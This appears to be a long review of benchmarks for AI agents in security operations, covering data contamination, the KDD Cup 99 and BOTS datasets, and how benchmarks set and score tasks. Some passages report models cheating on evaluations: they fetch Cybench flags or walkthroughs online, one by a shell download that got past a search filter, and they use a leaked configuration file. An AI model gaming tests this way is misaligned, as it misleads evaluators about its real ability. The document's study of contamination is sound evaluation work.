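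An AI agent's behaviour may depend on both its model and its harness, the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) examines whether a defender can identify the model and harness from the traces an attack leaves on its target, without seeing the agent's messages or internal workings. If these traces differ recognisably between agents, a diverse set of AI attackers would need several models and harnesses, and running one agent hundreds of times would add little variety.

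The agents' activity also looks different from a scripted attack. At Hugging Face they took about 3,500 actions a day, most of which failed. SecRespond checks that each attack has worked, so a defensive agent trained or tuned on such cases might see few failures. Human attackers fail too, and GAMBiT's keystroke records should contain many of their mistakes, but 20 people can't produce attempts at that rate.

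Rossey (2026), in *Why Past Cyberattacks Can't Prepare You for AI Threats*, recommends preparing with synthetic data and simulated attacks in isolated environments. The title is overstated, because the agents at Hugging Face still collected credentials and moved between systems, as human intruders have done for decades. Old cases can test whether an investigator recognises those steps, but not whether it can find them among as many failed attempts as the agents made.

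No public dataset seems to contain the victim's full telemetry from a real intrusion by AI agents. Hugging Face has published a written account but apparently not its logs, and TryHackMe's exercise uses invented records. Researchers can also stage such attacks. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026) describes an agent that attacks a laboratory network on its own and saves a time-stamped log of every exchange with the model and the network. That log would make a good basis for an answer key, but it covers the attacker's side, so researchers would also have to collect the attacked machines' logs to test a defender.

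## Reuse of datasets and contamination of AI models

Staging or recording an intrusion takes so much work that most researchers test on data somebody else has published. This makes detectors easier to compare, because if two teams use the same version of the same records, a difference in their scores can't come from the data. But as researchers keep using a popular dataset, they settle on methods that do well on it, whether or not those methods work anywhere else. The dataset also becomes outdated as attacks, software and ordinary traffic change.

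### KDD Cup 99

In 1999, researchers turned DARPA's 1998 recordings of a simulated air force base into the dataset for a machine-learning contest, KDD Cup 99. They condensed seven weeks of traffic into nearly five million training records, each describing one network connection. A record has 41 features, such as the number of failed logins or the number of recent connections to the same machine, and a label, which is either "normal" or the name of an attack.

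By 2009, papers were reporting detectors that caught 98% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%, yet few commercial products used such methods. In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues looked for an explanation in the dataset, which they described as the most widely used of its kind. They found that 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates.

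| | Records | Distinct records | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set, attacks | 3,925,650 | 262,178 | 93.3% |
| Training set, normal | 972,781 | 812,814 | 16.4% |
| Test set, attacks | 250,436 | 29,378 | 88.3% |
| Test set, normal | 60,591 | 47,911 | 20.9% |

Most attack records came from a few floods of near-identical traffic. Two of these, smurf and neptune, made up over 71% of the test set, so a detector that recognised only these two would have caught almost nine in ten attack records. The rarer attacks, such as those that give an intruder administrator privileges, hardly affected the score, although they are usually more harmful.

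Tavallaee and colleagues then trained seven standard machine-learning methods on three random samples each, producing 21 classifiers. All 21 correctly labelled the same 98% of the training records and 87% of the test records. So many records were easy that even a poor method would score in the high eighties on the test set, leaving a good one little room to score higher.

Comparisons between papers were also less fair than they looked. Some researchers trained on the training set and tested on the test set, while others drew both samples from the training set. Because 78% of the training records were duplicates, the second group would often have tested a detector on records identical to ones it had trained on. Engen, Vincent and Phalp note in *Exploring discrepancies in findings obtained with the KDD Cup '99 data set* that published findings on the dataset disagree.

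### NSL-KDD, and how long both datasets lasted

Tavallaee and colleagues corrected KDD Cup 99 and released the result as NSL-KDD. They removed duplicate records, then used 21 classifiers to judge how difficult each remaining record was and kept a larger share of the difficult ones. They kept all 407 training records that five or fewer classifiers labelled correctly, but only 6% of those that all 21 labelled correctly. NSL-KDD has 125,973 training records and 22,544 test records, which is small enough for researchers to use the whole set instead of each drawing a different sample.

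The effect of the duplicates is clearest in one of the seven methods, the support vector machine. After the team trained all seven on part of NSL-KDD, it scored only 65% on the original test set, largely because it misjudged a single record that occurred very often. It was the only method that scored higher on the new test set, where that record appears once.

NSL-KDD favours difficult records, so it may have a higher share of wrong labels than the deduplicated original, a drawback the team doesn't discuss. If a record has the wrong label, good classifiers will predict a different one, so the record will look difficult and probably be kept. The team did acknowledge that some of the problems McHugh had found in the simulated traffic remained, but defended the dataset by arguing that researchers had few public alternatives.

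KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD stayed in use long after better datasets existed. *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018) was still looking for alternatives to KDD Cup 99. Siddique, Akhtar and colleagues (2019), in *KDD Cup 99 Data Sets*, called the dataset's extensive use in recent studies "a matter of concern". *Intrusion Detection Systems Using Support Vector Machines on the KDDCUP'99 and NSL-KDD* (2022) is a survey devoted to studies that applied one method, the support vector machine, to the two datasets.

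*Machine Learning-Assisted Intrusion Detection for Enhancing Internet of Things Security* (2024) still presents both as benchmark datasets, although their traffic comes from a 1998 simulation of an air force base, which had little in common with connected household devices. It also dates the release of KDD Cup 99 to 1996, two years before Lincoln Laboratory generated the traffic.

Anyone repeating the NSL-KDD experiments now has to rely on a copy. UNB, the Canadian university where the team worked, says on its page for the dataset that NSL-KDD is currently unavailable. FKIE-CAD's catalogue points to an unofficial copy in an individual's GitHub account.

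### What changes with language models

A classifier trained on KDD Cup 99 learned only from that dataset's records, whereas developers train a language model on a large part of the public web, which may include the test cases, other people's solutions and reports of the incident on which the cases are based. This contamination can be accidental, and the team running the test usually can't inspect the training data to check for it.

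An agent with internet access can also look up the answer during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this "solution contamination" and distinguishes it from training data contamination. An incident that happened after a model's training ended can't be in its training data, but the agent may still find a write-up online.

The test environment can also leak answers. CAISI once found that agents had discovered a solution in a configuration file left where they could read it.

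### Boss of the SOC

Splunk, a SIEM vendor, first ran its Boss of the SOC contest (BOTS) in 2016. Teams search the telemetry of a fictional company and answer questions about how it was attacked. In *Boss of the SOC Scoring Server, Questions and Answers, and Dataset*, Kovar announced the public release of the first dataset, which covers two staged attacks, a website defacement and a ransomware infection. Splunk provided the questions and answers only on request.

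Splunk kept the answers off its own website, but this did little to protect them because anyone who solved a question could publish the solution. aldeid's *Advanced Persitent Threat*, a public wiki page, goes through the first dataset question by question, with the searches that lead to each answer. A blogger published another walkthrough, *Boss of the SOC v1 (2015) Website Defacement* (2025), and Securitricks' *Splunk BOTS* offers questions with hints and official answers. Splunk released the second dataset with its questions and answers. By then the contests had drawn over 10,000 participants, according to Splunk's *Boss of the SOC 2.0 Dataset, Questions and Answers Open-Sourced*.

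BOTS is excellent teaching material, and college exercises such as samsclass.info's *Boss of the SOC v1* use it. Its official questions and scoring system also make it attractive for testing AI agents. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026) used BOTS data to test a system that ranks suspicious network traffic and passes it to language models for triage.

Meyerovich (2025) says in *Breaking BOTS* that AI agents solved most of a contest in under ten minutes, while people take a full day, and that organisers then began to ban the agents. Meyerovich runs a company that makes investigation software, so this is a vendor's account. The speed alone also doesn't show whether the agents investigated quickly or already knew the answers.

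### Answering without the logs

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested directly for leaked answers, although they mainly wanted to compare what agents achieve for a given amount of money. They measured attack skills with Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and defence skills with 31 questions from the first BOTS dataset, worth 10,300 points. The agents could search the telemetry, run programs and make a few outside enquiries, such as web searches. A wrong answer brought a hint that reduced the points available. The researchers ran each question three times and filtered out competition write-ups by keyword.

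A filter can't remove what a model has already learned, so the team also ran six models once without any tools. In one version, the model saw only the question. In the other, it also received the official answers to any earlier questions that the current one depended on.

| Model | Full agent | No tools, earlier answers supplied | No tools, question only | Tool calls by full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
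| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.9% | 74.8% | 50.0% | 603 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.1% | 39.3% | 18.4% | 1,567 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 77.2% | 50.5% | 1,357 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 19.9% | 14.6% | 309 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7% | 18.9% | 13.1% | 1,867 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 62.1% | 54.9% | 1,481 |

Three of the six models earned about half the points without seeing any log entries. They may have answered some questions from general knowledge, and Kassianik and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with contamination. Publishing the no-tools score for each question would help distinguish memory from general knowledge. For example, one question in aldeid's walkthrough asks for the first password the attacker tried, which nobody could infer from the question alone. A correct answer to it would be much stronger evidence of memory than a correct guess about what kind of tool the attacker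 used.

The version with earlier answers is the fairer comparison because the full agents also received those answers for 23 of the 31 questions. Compared with that version, access to all the telemetry and tools raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by only 14 percentage points, but Claude Fable 5's by 69. The two models have nearly the same scores on the full test, but Fable's is much better evidence that it can investigate.

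A low score without tools doesn't prove that a model was never trained on the answers. The model may decline to guess an address it can't verify, then recognise the right one when it appears in the logs. A model that scores high without tools might also be able to find the same answers by searching, so its score doesn't show that it depends on memory.

Contamination also complicates the study's main finding. Larger budgets generally led to more solutions on Cybench but made little difference on BOTS, where doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit, for example, raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that defence depends more on disciplined tool use than on the amount of reasoning. But a model that had memorised the answers would also need few searches, which could help explain why Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with so few tool calls. Memorisation can't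 be the whole explanation, because Fable made even fewer calls and showed little sign of it, while GPT-5.5 had memorised the most and made more than twice as many calls as Opus.

Scores also changed when the team reused the same questions. When it retested the three GPT-5.6 models ten days later, after OpenAI had verified the team's account, each scored 12 to 14 points lower on BOTS. Sol fell to 78.8%, barely above its 77.2% without tools. The team doesn't attribute the drop to the verification, since the provider's systems may also have changed.

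### Other evidence from security benchmarks

Some agents have looked up answers during tests. CAISI searched its records of past tests and found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench puzzle by finding the flag or a walkthrough online, and one in which o3 did the same. In one of the GPT-5 cases, the model downloaded a walkthrough through the command shell, which a filter on its web-search tool would not have stopped, and searched it for text in the format of a flag.

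These cases are few, and CAISI found none among the other models it checked, but newer models also look for solutions. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists searching the internet for solutions among the common ways models tried to cheat in its hacking tests. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently looking for benchmark solutions too.

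Evidence of contaminated training data is usually less direct. According to a chart note in Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, some older models' Cybench results were adjusted downwards because of contamination. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), which compares people and AI agents on two reverse-engineering puzzles, can't rule out prior exposure to the source code.

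### SRE-Bench: programs written from scratch

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. Incident responders do this with malicious software they find on a victim's machine. If a model recognises the program, it can skip much of the work. To prevent this, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 new programs, including four harmless imitations of malware, for SRE-Bench, the benchmark they present in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. The programs average about 17,000 lines of code, and the work took experts more than 5,000 hours. The team compiled the programs with different settings and protections to produce 262 test files, each with six tasks.

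The team took unusual care to prevent leaks. During development, it had AI agents look for shortcuts. One agent found a hidden feature by searching for its name, which the developers had left in the program as readable text. They removed the name and added a check for similar mistakes. The paper also omits or changes details that could help a future model.

Spence and colleagues also tested whether this effort was worthwhile. They gave two models the same kind of task, based on file compression, with three programs in eight versions each.

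| Program | Origin | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by GPT-5.5 | Average cost per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | New, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $0.90 to $1.60 |
| Gzip variant | Public program with about 200 changed lines | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | $2.19 to $2.78 |
| RevCompress | New, full-sized | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 to $31.45 |

The Gzip result suggests that changing a few details of a public program doesn't stop a model from recognising it. The Minimal result shows that a new program can still be easy. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of contamination, because RevCompress may be harder to understand than Gzip. To isolate it, the team would have needed two equally complex programs, only one of which was public.

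Writing new programs didn't keep the benchmark difficult for long, so a private test can become too easy even if nothing leaks. With safeguards on, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 31.5% of the files that gave a gradable result, and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 26.9%. Without safeguards or spending limits, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on an average attempt and 99.2% within four attempts.

### Knowing the attack and knowing the case

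General knowledge of attacks is not contamination. A good investigator at the accountancy firm would know that phishing attachments often start scripts and that intruders tend to reuse stolen accounts, so a model that learned this in training has learned part of the job. The evaluation is contaminated if the model has also learned from a published solution that the payroll folder was exfiltrated at 10.20, because it can then answer the question without investigating.

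In some cases, whether prior knowledge is unfair depends partly on what the test is supposed to measure. The best detection score on any SecRespond host was on the one attacked through a well-known flaw in a logging component, a flaw that a defender ought to know. Recognising Gzip inside an unfamiliar program is also a useful skill, since programmers often reuse public code, but Spence and colleagues want to exclude it because they are testing whether a model can understand a program nobody has described to it.

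Builders can separate the two kinds of knowledge by changing the facts of a case. If the builder moves the theft from 10.20 to 11.45 throughout the firm's logs, an agent that investigates will report the new time, while one that relies on memory may still report the old one. General knowledge of phishing would be just as useful as before. The checks that Kassianik and colleagues recommend include altering questions in this way and asking the agent for an answer before it has searched anything.

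### Remedies and what they cost

Each remedy gives up something different.

| Remedy | What it protects against | Cost in openness | Cost in comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Training and look-up | High: outsiders can't check the cases | Low while the owner keeps running it |
| Incidents later than training | Training | None | High: newer models need newer incidents |
| Altered details | Memory of exact answers | None | Moderate: each version is a new test |
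| Marker strings | Training on marked files | None | None |
| Regular replacement | Both, for a time | Low: the owner can release old versions | High: old and new scores differ in meaning |
| Limited internet access | Look-up | None | Low if everyone applies the same limits |

A private test set is the strongest protection, but others have to trust its owner. Spence and colleagues don't release their programs but offer to test other people's agents. This keeps the conditions the same for everyone, but outsiders can't check the labels, as with any restricted data. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the test material and must also be trusted not to train on it.

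Evaluators can keep all the material public if they use incidents that occurred after a model's training, as Jajodia and colleagues did in their separate SIABench trial. However, sanitizing real records can take months, and developers may have trained new models on press reports of an incident before its records are ready for release. Evaluators also still need to limit the agent's internet access, since it could otherwise look the incident up.

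Altering details takes less work, and builders can automate it, as Chona and colleagues did with the OTRF recordings. But small changes may leave a case recognisable, as with Gzip, and larger ones can destroy evidence. For example, the first BOTS dataset contains fingerprints of malicious files that an analyst can look up in VirusTotal, a public database of malware. If the builder replaced those fingerprints, the look-up would fail, and the agent couldn't complete a normal step in the investigation.

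A marker string is a long random string of text that the builder puts in every file of a test so that model developers can find the files and exclude them from training. If a model can later reproduce the string, it has probably trained on one of the files. Adding the string takes almost no effort, but the method depends on developers' cooperation and doesn't cover text without the string, which is likely to include walkthroughs that people write in their own words.

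Splunk has regularly replaced the dataset in its contest. It kept the second dataset private while it was still running events with it, and planned to release most of it once the third was in use. This is a sensible compromise between secrecy and openness, but researchers don't always switch to the newer datasets. Kassianik and colleagues used the first dataset in 2026 although two later ones were available, and they say that comparable results for several models on the later ones don't yet exist. Researchers kept using KDD Cup 99 for much the same reason, since they needed old scores to compare new methods with.

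Limiting internet access also makes evaluations less realistic. Analysts routinely look up file fingerprints and technical documentation, so an agent without access can't work as they do. CAISI now lets agents in its cybersecurity tests install software and visit an approved list of sites. It also recommends that benchmark builders publish such rules, because it had been running a programming benchmark with internet access while others ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading their records. CAISI also suggests sharing solutions only on request, but this seems less promising after Splunk's experience.

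Running the questions once without tools takes little effort and requires no secrecy or new data, though it doesn't remedy contamination. Kassianik and colleagues consider contamination checks mandatory before anyone treats a score on a public SOC benchmark as a measure of investigative skill. Their results support this, since GPT-5.6 Sol would have appeared slightly better than Claude Fable 5 without the check.

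## Setting the task and scoring the agent

Even on a case no model has seen, an agent's score depends on how the builder turns the evidence into a task. For the payroll theft at the accountancy firm, the builder could give the agent the first alert and ask where the payroll folder went, or hand over all the firm's logs and ask for every record the intruder caused. The builder could also show the agent one minute of the file server's log and ask whether an intruder had arrived from another machine, or supply a copy of the laptop's memory with a list of questions, as a training course would.

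Four benchmarks published in 2026 correspond roughly to these four tasks:

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it must return | Who built it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ExCyTIn-Bench* | One alert, a question and a searchable database | Usually one name, address or identifier | Mostly Microsoft, which sells security products |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | A searchable database of Windows logs | The exact time of every malicious event | Simbian, which sells AI security agents |
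| AuditBench | A selected stretch of log | A verdict, or the details of one kind of attack activity | Two universities and Google, which sells security products |
| SIABench | Files from an incident, with tools and questions, or a single alert | Answers, or a verdict on the alert | Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency |

SIABench is the only one of the four without an author at a company that sells security products.

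### Questions along a chain of evidence

Twelve researchers, nine of them at Microsoft, staged eight attacks for *ExCyTIn-Bench* on Alpine Ski House, a fictional company used to demonstrate security products. Each attack imitates a known one, such as a ransomware campaign from 2021. The attacks lasted from 11 minutes to more than five days, and each set off between 157 and 2,770 alerts. The logs fill 57 database tables, which the agent searches by writing SQL queries.

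The researchers first had a language model read everything about an incident and write questions. Many of the questions were generic, and some had no definite answer or tested general security knowledge that wasn't in the logs. The researchers then switched to a graph-based method. Each alert in Microsoft's system lists the accounts, machines, files and addresses involved, which the researchers call entities. The graph connects each alert to its entities, so two alerts that share an entity are linked through it.

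Suppose three of the accountancy firm's rules had fired instead of one. The first alert lists the attachment, its sender and the laptop. The second, for an unusual sign-in, lists the laptop and the file server. The third, for a large transfer, lists the file server and an outside address. The method would produce a question like this:

1. A program picks two alerts, here the first and the third.
2. From the first alert it takes the two entities farthest from the third, the attachment and its sender. These become the background to the question.
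3. From the third alert it takes the entity farthest from the first, the outside address. This is the answer.
4. A language model writes a question that connects the two, such as "An employee opened this attachment from this sender. Which outside address later received a large transfer?"
5. A language model also turns the shortest route through the graph into a worked solution: the laptop, then the file server, then the address.

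The method produced 7,542 questions, 589 of which form the test set. The answers come from the graph, so nobody has to label the logs by hand to find them.

The worked solution also allows credit for partial progress. A correct final answer earns 1. An agent that answers incorrectly can still earn 0.4 for naming the step just before the end, 0.16 for the step before that, and so on, with each value 0.4 times the previous one. An agent that named the laptop and the file server but gave the wrong address would earn 0.56. Partial credit stays below 0.67 however long the chain is.

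The program looks for these steps in the submitted answer, not in the agent's queries. An agent that traced the theft to the file server but submitted only a wrong address would score zero, while one that wrote out its whole route would score 0.56. The formula also has no penalty for wrong statements, so an agent gains by mentioning everything it came across.

Partial credit may not matter much in practice. On one attack, which has only 11 questions, 17 of the 19 tested models have rewards that are exact multiples of 1/11, so they apparently earned no partial credit on it.

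### What the best models scored, and where the answers were

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average reward in the 2026 paper, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. Both models date from late 2025. Claude did better on five of the eight attacks and GPT-5.1 on the other three, so the results are too close to say which is the better investigator. The highest reward on any attack was 0.825, for an email fraud. On the hardest attack, an intrusion that began with a phishing link, no model exceeded 0.506.

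The main difficulty was writing valid queries. The agents don't receive a description of the tables, so they have to discover what each contains. Across models, the share of queries that ran successfully correlated with the reward at 0.86. A model could therefore score badly because it handles databases poorly, even if it would reason well about the evidence after retrieving it. This is still fair to test, since SOC analysts have to search databases too, but they would normally know the layout of their company's logs.

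The researchers also changed which logs GPT-4o, an older model, could search:

| Logs available | Logs from one attack | All 44 days of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts and ordinary logs | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| Ordinary logs only | 0.213 | 0.184 |
| Alerts only | 0.459 | 0.382 |

Removing the ordinary logs improved the score by over three-quarters. The paper explains that the questions come from the alert tables, so the other logs mostly make the answers harder to find. Basing the questions on alerts is a serious limitation in a test of investigation. At the accountancy firm, no rule fired on the second laptop, so the graph would contain no alert for it and the method could not produce a question that depended on one. An agent could therefore score very well on *ExCyTIn-Bench* and still leave that laptop infected.

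Searching all 44 days lowered the score only slightly, but the questions often mention when something happened, which tells the agent where to look.

This method avoids the lucky guesses that multiple-choice questions allow (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's product teams can use the benchmark to compare models' performance and cost when choosing one for a feature. The paper says models were unlikely to have seen the test because it was new. That argument is weaker for models trained since October 2025, when Microsoft was already promoting the benchmark.

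### Open search through Windows logs

In the Cyber Defense Benchmark, the agent looks for signs of an attack without being given any questions. Chona and colleagues at Simbian tested models on 26 campaigns built from the OTRF recordings, which together cover 105 attack procedures. Each campaign has 75,000 to 135,000 log records. The agent searches them with SQL and has to submit the exact time of each malicious event. It can run up to 50 queries, according to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*. To read a whole log within that limit, it would have to read 1,500 to 2,700 records per query on average, so it has to decide what to search for.

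To pass, a model must find at least half of the malicious events under every ATT&CK tactic. Chona and colleagues call this the minimum for unsupervised use in a SOC. In April 2026 they reported results for five models, and none passed. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics, while the other four didn't reach it on any. No model found every malicious event in any run.

Simbian announced a larger test of 11 models the same month, and again none passed. According to Black Hat MEA, the test took more than 880 runs, or about three per model for each campaign.

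| Model | Coverage score | Malicious events found | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.46 | 4.49% | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 2.24% | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not given | 1.44% | $0.19 |

The first two columns of results can differ widely if some tactics have far more events than others. Simbian says that Claude Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of the attack evidence per tactic but less than 5% of all malicious events. Suppose one tactic has 10 events and the agent finds 9 (90%), while another has 1,000 and it finds 20 (2%). The average over the two tactics is 46%, but the agent has found only 29 of 1,010 events, or 2.9%.

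To pass, a model has to score at least 50% on every tactic separately, and in the published paper Claude Opus 4.6 fell short on eight of them. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* reports a score of 46% where 50% was needed, which makes the result look closer to a pass than it was.

One common error was stopping too soon. Some models treated the search as complete while they still had queries left. The benchmark never shows them how many events remain.

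### What the failure of all the models shows

The scoring rule gives little credit to an agent that reports the way an analyst would. One theft of passwords can produce many log records, and an analyst would normally describe it once, with a time and perhaps an example. The benchmark counts each malicious event separately, so if a theft produced 200 events, an agent that identified it but submitted only one event would get credit for 0.5% of it. The very low share of events found may therefore partly reflect how few events the models submitted. This can't explain the whole shortfall, because the models also missed entire categories of attack.

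The labels come from detection rules written in Sigma, a public format. A simple program that ran the same rules over the logs would presumably find nearly all the labelled events. In a working SOC, the SIEM runs such rules continuously, and an agent would start from the resulting alerts. The benchmark is a good test of whether a model can hunt without those alerts, which matters for attacks that no rule covers. But the labels can't include such attacks, so an agent that found one would get no credit for it.

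The pass mark also depends only on recall. A SOC could not use an agent that marked every record as malicious, but that agent would pass unless the software limits or penalises wrong answers.

Simbian has a commercial interest in the finding that unaided models fail. The company argues that a model needs a "sophisticated harness" to defend a network, SecurityBrief reports, and it sells agents built that way. That doesn't make the result wrong. The paper's conclusion that current models are poorly suited to open-ended hunting was reasonable for the models of April 2026. The result is weaker evidence of what a good product could do with the same models, or of how models released since then would perform.

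### Judging a selected stretch of log

AuditBench removes most of the search through the logs. Anand and colleagues assume that an alert has already led the analyst to a stretch of log. The model reads that stretch and either classifies it as an attack or a false alarm, or looks for one kind of activity (persistence, lateral movement or exfiltration).

The benchmark has 51 scenarios. The team took 26 from OpTC and recorded the other 25 on its own virtual machines, following published instructions for imitating ATT&CK techniques. In its five harmless recordings, someone installed software, managed files, browsed the web or did routine administration. The team deliberately did nothing else on the machines during an attack or a harmless activity, so these recordings have much less background activity than a computer in everyday use.

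Operating systems record so much activity that one three-minute recording of lateral movement contains 1,782,760 lines. The team therefore also prepared a compact version, which reduces each entry to a program, an action and the thing it acted on. The compact version of the same recording has 3,189 lines.

For all three investigation tasks, a program checks the time of the activity. It also checks the name of the ATT&CK technique in the persistence task, the machine reached in the lateral movement task, and the file's name and location in the exfiltration task.

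This rule makes a lucky guess unlikely, since a model that said only "data theft took place" would not have named the file. It can also reject a sound answer, for instance if the model recognises how an intruder kept access but labels it with a neighbouring ATT&CK technique.

The five models, all from 2025, did best on exfiltration, where several found most of the thefts with few false alarms. On the other tasks, they often reported harmless activity as an attack. Their explanations suggest that two common causes were unusual file or program names and large amounts of activity in a short time. Both can be signs of an attack, but software updates and backups can look much the same. When the models identified a real attack, their explanations were usually accurate and added few false details.

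The good results on exfiltration come from only seven scenarios, two of them from OpTC. Each of those two contains one exfiltration, so a model's detection rate on OpTC can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Larger models didn't always do better than smaller ones. The compact logs improved results on every task for some models but not for all, and a change in the instructions could help one model and harm another on the same data. Anand and colleagues therefore warn against using their benchmark to rank models without trying several setups. They recommend using it to find which design works best with a given model, which seems right for a test of this size.

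### Exercises written for human analysts

SIABench uses 25 free scenarios, with 229 questions, from CyberDefenders, Blue Team Labs Online and TryHackMe, three platforms that train security analysts. The scenarios cover network recordings (8), computer memory and disks (7), malicious files (6), and a mixture of phishing material and logs (4). A separate triage set has 135 alerts, some real and some false. The benchmark judges agents by the standard of a junior analyst because Jajodia and colleagues expect companies to automate junior work first.

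The agent works at a command line with forensic tools and can install more. The researchers checked by hand that each question could be answered with these tools, because the original exercises sometimes relied on programs with a graphical interface. They took the answers from official and public write-ups and verified them against the files.

A senior SOC expert who helped build the dataset noticed that the original questions revealed too much. An analyst could learn from "What are the attacker's two IP addresses?" that there were two, and from "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" that a port scan took place. The researchers rewrote such questions so that the agent first has to establish whether there was a scan and then name the address. They also removed questions that depended on outside knowledge, such as the name of a ransomware family.

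The rewritten questions are better, but they still guide the agent. Asking whether there is evidence of password theft directs the agent to look for it, which nobody at the accountancy firm would have known to do. All 25 scenarios contain a real attack, so "yes" is usually a good guess. Jajodia and colleagues acknowledge that using guided questions is a limitation.

Removing outside knowledge makes the questions a cleaner measure of how well an agent reasons from the supplied evidence, but it also leaves out a useful part of the job. A responder who recognises a ransomware family may know how it spreads and whether a decryption tool exists.

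The researchers tested 11 models, four with downloadable weights, and published the results in March 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, did much better than earlier models, especially on complex tasks, but still had considerable room for improvement. The researchers deliberately gave the models little support beyond the tools, so the results reflect the models themselves, not a finished product.

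### Newer models in November 2026

All the results so far are for models released before the autumn of 2026. Two companies have since published tests that include newer ones.

On 2 December, *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) announced an open benchmark from Cisco that covers attacking systems, investigating attacks and repairing vulnerabilities. The defensive part has 325 scored questions across 37 investigation scenarios, which include searching Windows telemetry and analysing phishing campaigns. Among 28 models tested by 10 November, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best investigation score, 76.6%, according to 商傳媒's *資安代理人防禦成效難量化 開源基準Sec-ACE測評出爐* (2026).

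The models did less well at hunting for threats in Windows telemetry. Antipov (2026), in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону*, reports that even the best answered only 64.3% of those questions correctly. The Cyber Defense Benchmark paper also tested hunting in Windows logs, and reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found just 3.8% of malicious events. Models had improved in the seven months between the two tests, but the tasks also differ. In Sec-ACE, the agent answers questions that contain some information about what to look for. Nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from better models until someone runs the newer models on the older benchmark.

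The other company, GreyNoise, collects and sells data about attacks on internet-facing systems. Its AI Cyber Index, launched on 12 November, tests 46 models on 145 problems of three kinds. In two kinds, the model writes a rule that detects malicious network traffic or malicious files. In the third, attack forensics, it returns a list of evidence. GreyNoise's software runs each answer against recorded data and compares the result with the company's labels. The index reports task performance, refusal rates, time and cost.

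GreyNoise has eight years of recordings of attackers' behaviour, which few evaluation builders can match. But it made the labels itself, and customers already use them in its products. If a model disagreed with a label, outsiders would need the recordings to check which was wrong.

### Exact matches, shared words and LLM judges

A builder can score an answer by requiring an exact match, by counting the words it shares with the answer key, or by asking a language model to judge it. Suppose the right answer is that the intruder copied a folder called "Salaries". The table shows how each rule would treat four possible answers. The word-overlap column compares each answer with the key "The intruder copied the folder Salaries", using the measure and threshold from SIR-Bench, which counts a score above 0.42 as correct.

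| Answer | Exact match with "Salaries" | Word overlap | A judge that makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Correct | 0.29, wrong | Correct |
| The intruder copied the folder Salaries | Wrong | 1.00, correct | Correct |
| The intruder copied the folder Invoices | Wrong | 0.83, correct | Wrong |
| Staff pay records left the firm | Wrong | 0.17, wrong | Correct, if the key allows a description |

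Exact matching works well when the answer is a single value and the builder tells the agent which format to use. It takes little compute, gives the same result every time and never gives credit for naming the wrong folder. But it also tests whether the agent follows the format. *ExCyTIn-Bench* used GPT-4o as a judge because models sometimes ignored the answer template, and exact matching would have marked those answers wrong even when they were correct.

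Word overlap is the least suitable rule for scoring incident reports because it gives every word equal weight, while the most important word in a finding is often a name or number.

LLM judges handle differences in wording much better, but the evidence on their reliability is mixed. AWS's team gave up on using an LLM to match findings in SIR-Bench, while SecRespond's three judges agreed closely with a security expert. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues gave SecRespond's judges the checkpoints as grading criteria, so each decision was narrow. The two teams may also have used models of different quality, so the comparison doesn't prove that narrower criteria explain the different results.

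The judge in *ExCyTIn-Bench* has an even narrower task, usually comparing one name or identifier with another. The researchers checked its decisions by hand and found it suitable. The judge, GPT-4o, was also one of the tested models, so it graded its own answers, but there was little room for bias when the answer was an account number.

For some tasks, a builder can score the agent without judging the text of its written answer. GreyNoise runs a model's detection rule to see what it catches, so a rule can earn credit even if it looks nothing like an expert's. The recordings need plenty of harmless activity for this to work, because a rule that matches everything also catches every attack. In Sec-ACE, a language model grades each repair to vulnerable software, and where possible the researchers also check that the program still works and that a known attack on it now fails.

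### Query limits, instructions and retries

A model's score can depend heavily on how many turns it is allowed. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, rewards rose steeply as the researchers raised the limit from 5 turns to 15, then levelled off by 25. o4-mini and GPT-4o both earned roughly 0.07 with 5 turns, but with 25 turns o4-mini earned about 0.37 and GPT-4o about 0.3. Testing only with the 5-turn limit would have missed this difference between the models.

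Allowing more turns helps only if the agent uses them. In Simbian's test, raising the limit from 50 queries to 100 would not have helped the models that stopped early, though an instruction to keep checking might have.

The *ExCyTIn-Bench* researchers also tried different instructions on three older models, with a limit of 15 turns:

| Setup | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 0.260 | 0.165 | 0.219 |
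| Advice to use the alert tables | 0.273 | 0.290 | 0.259 |
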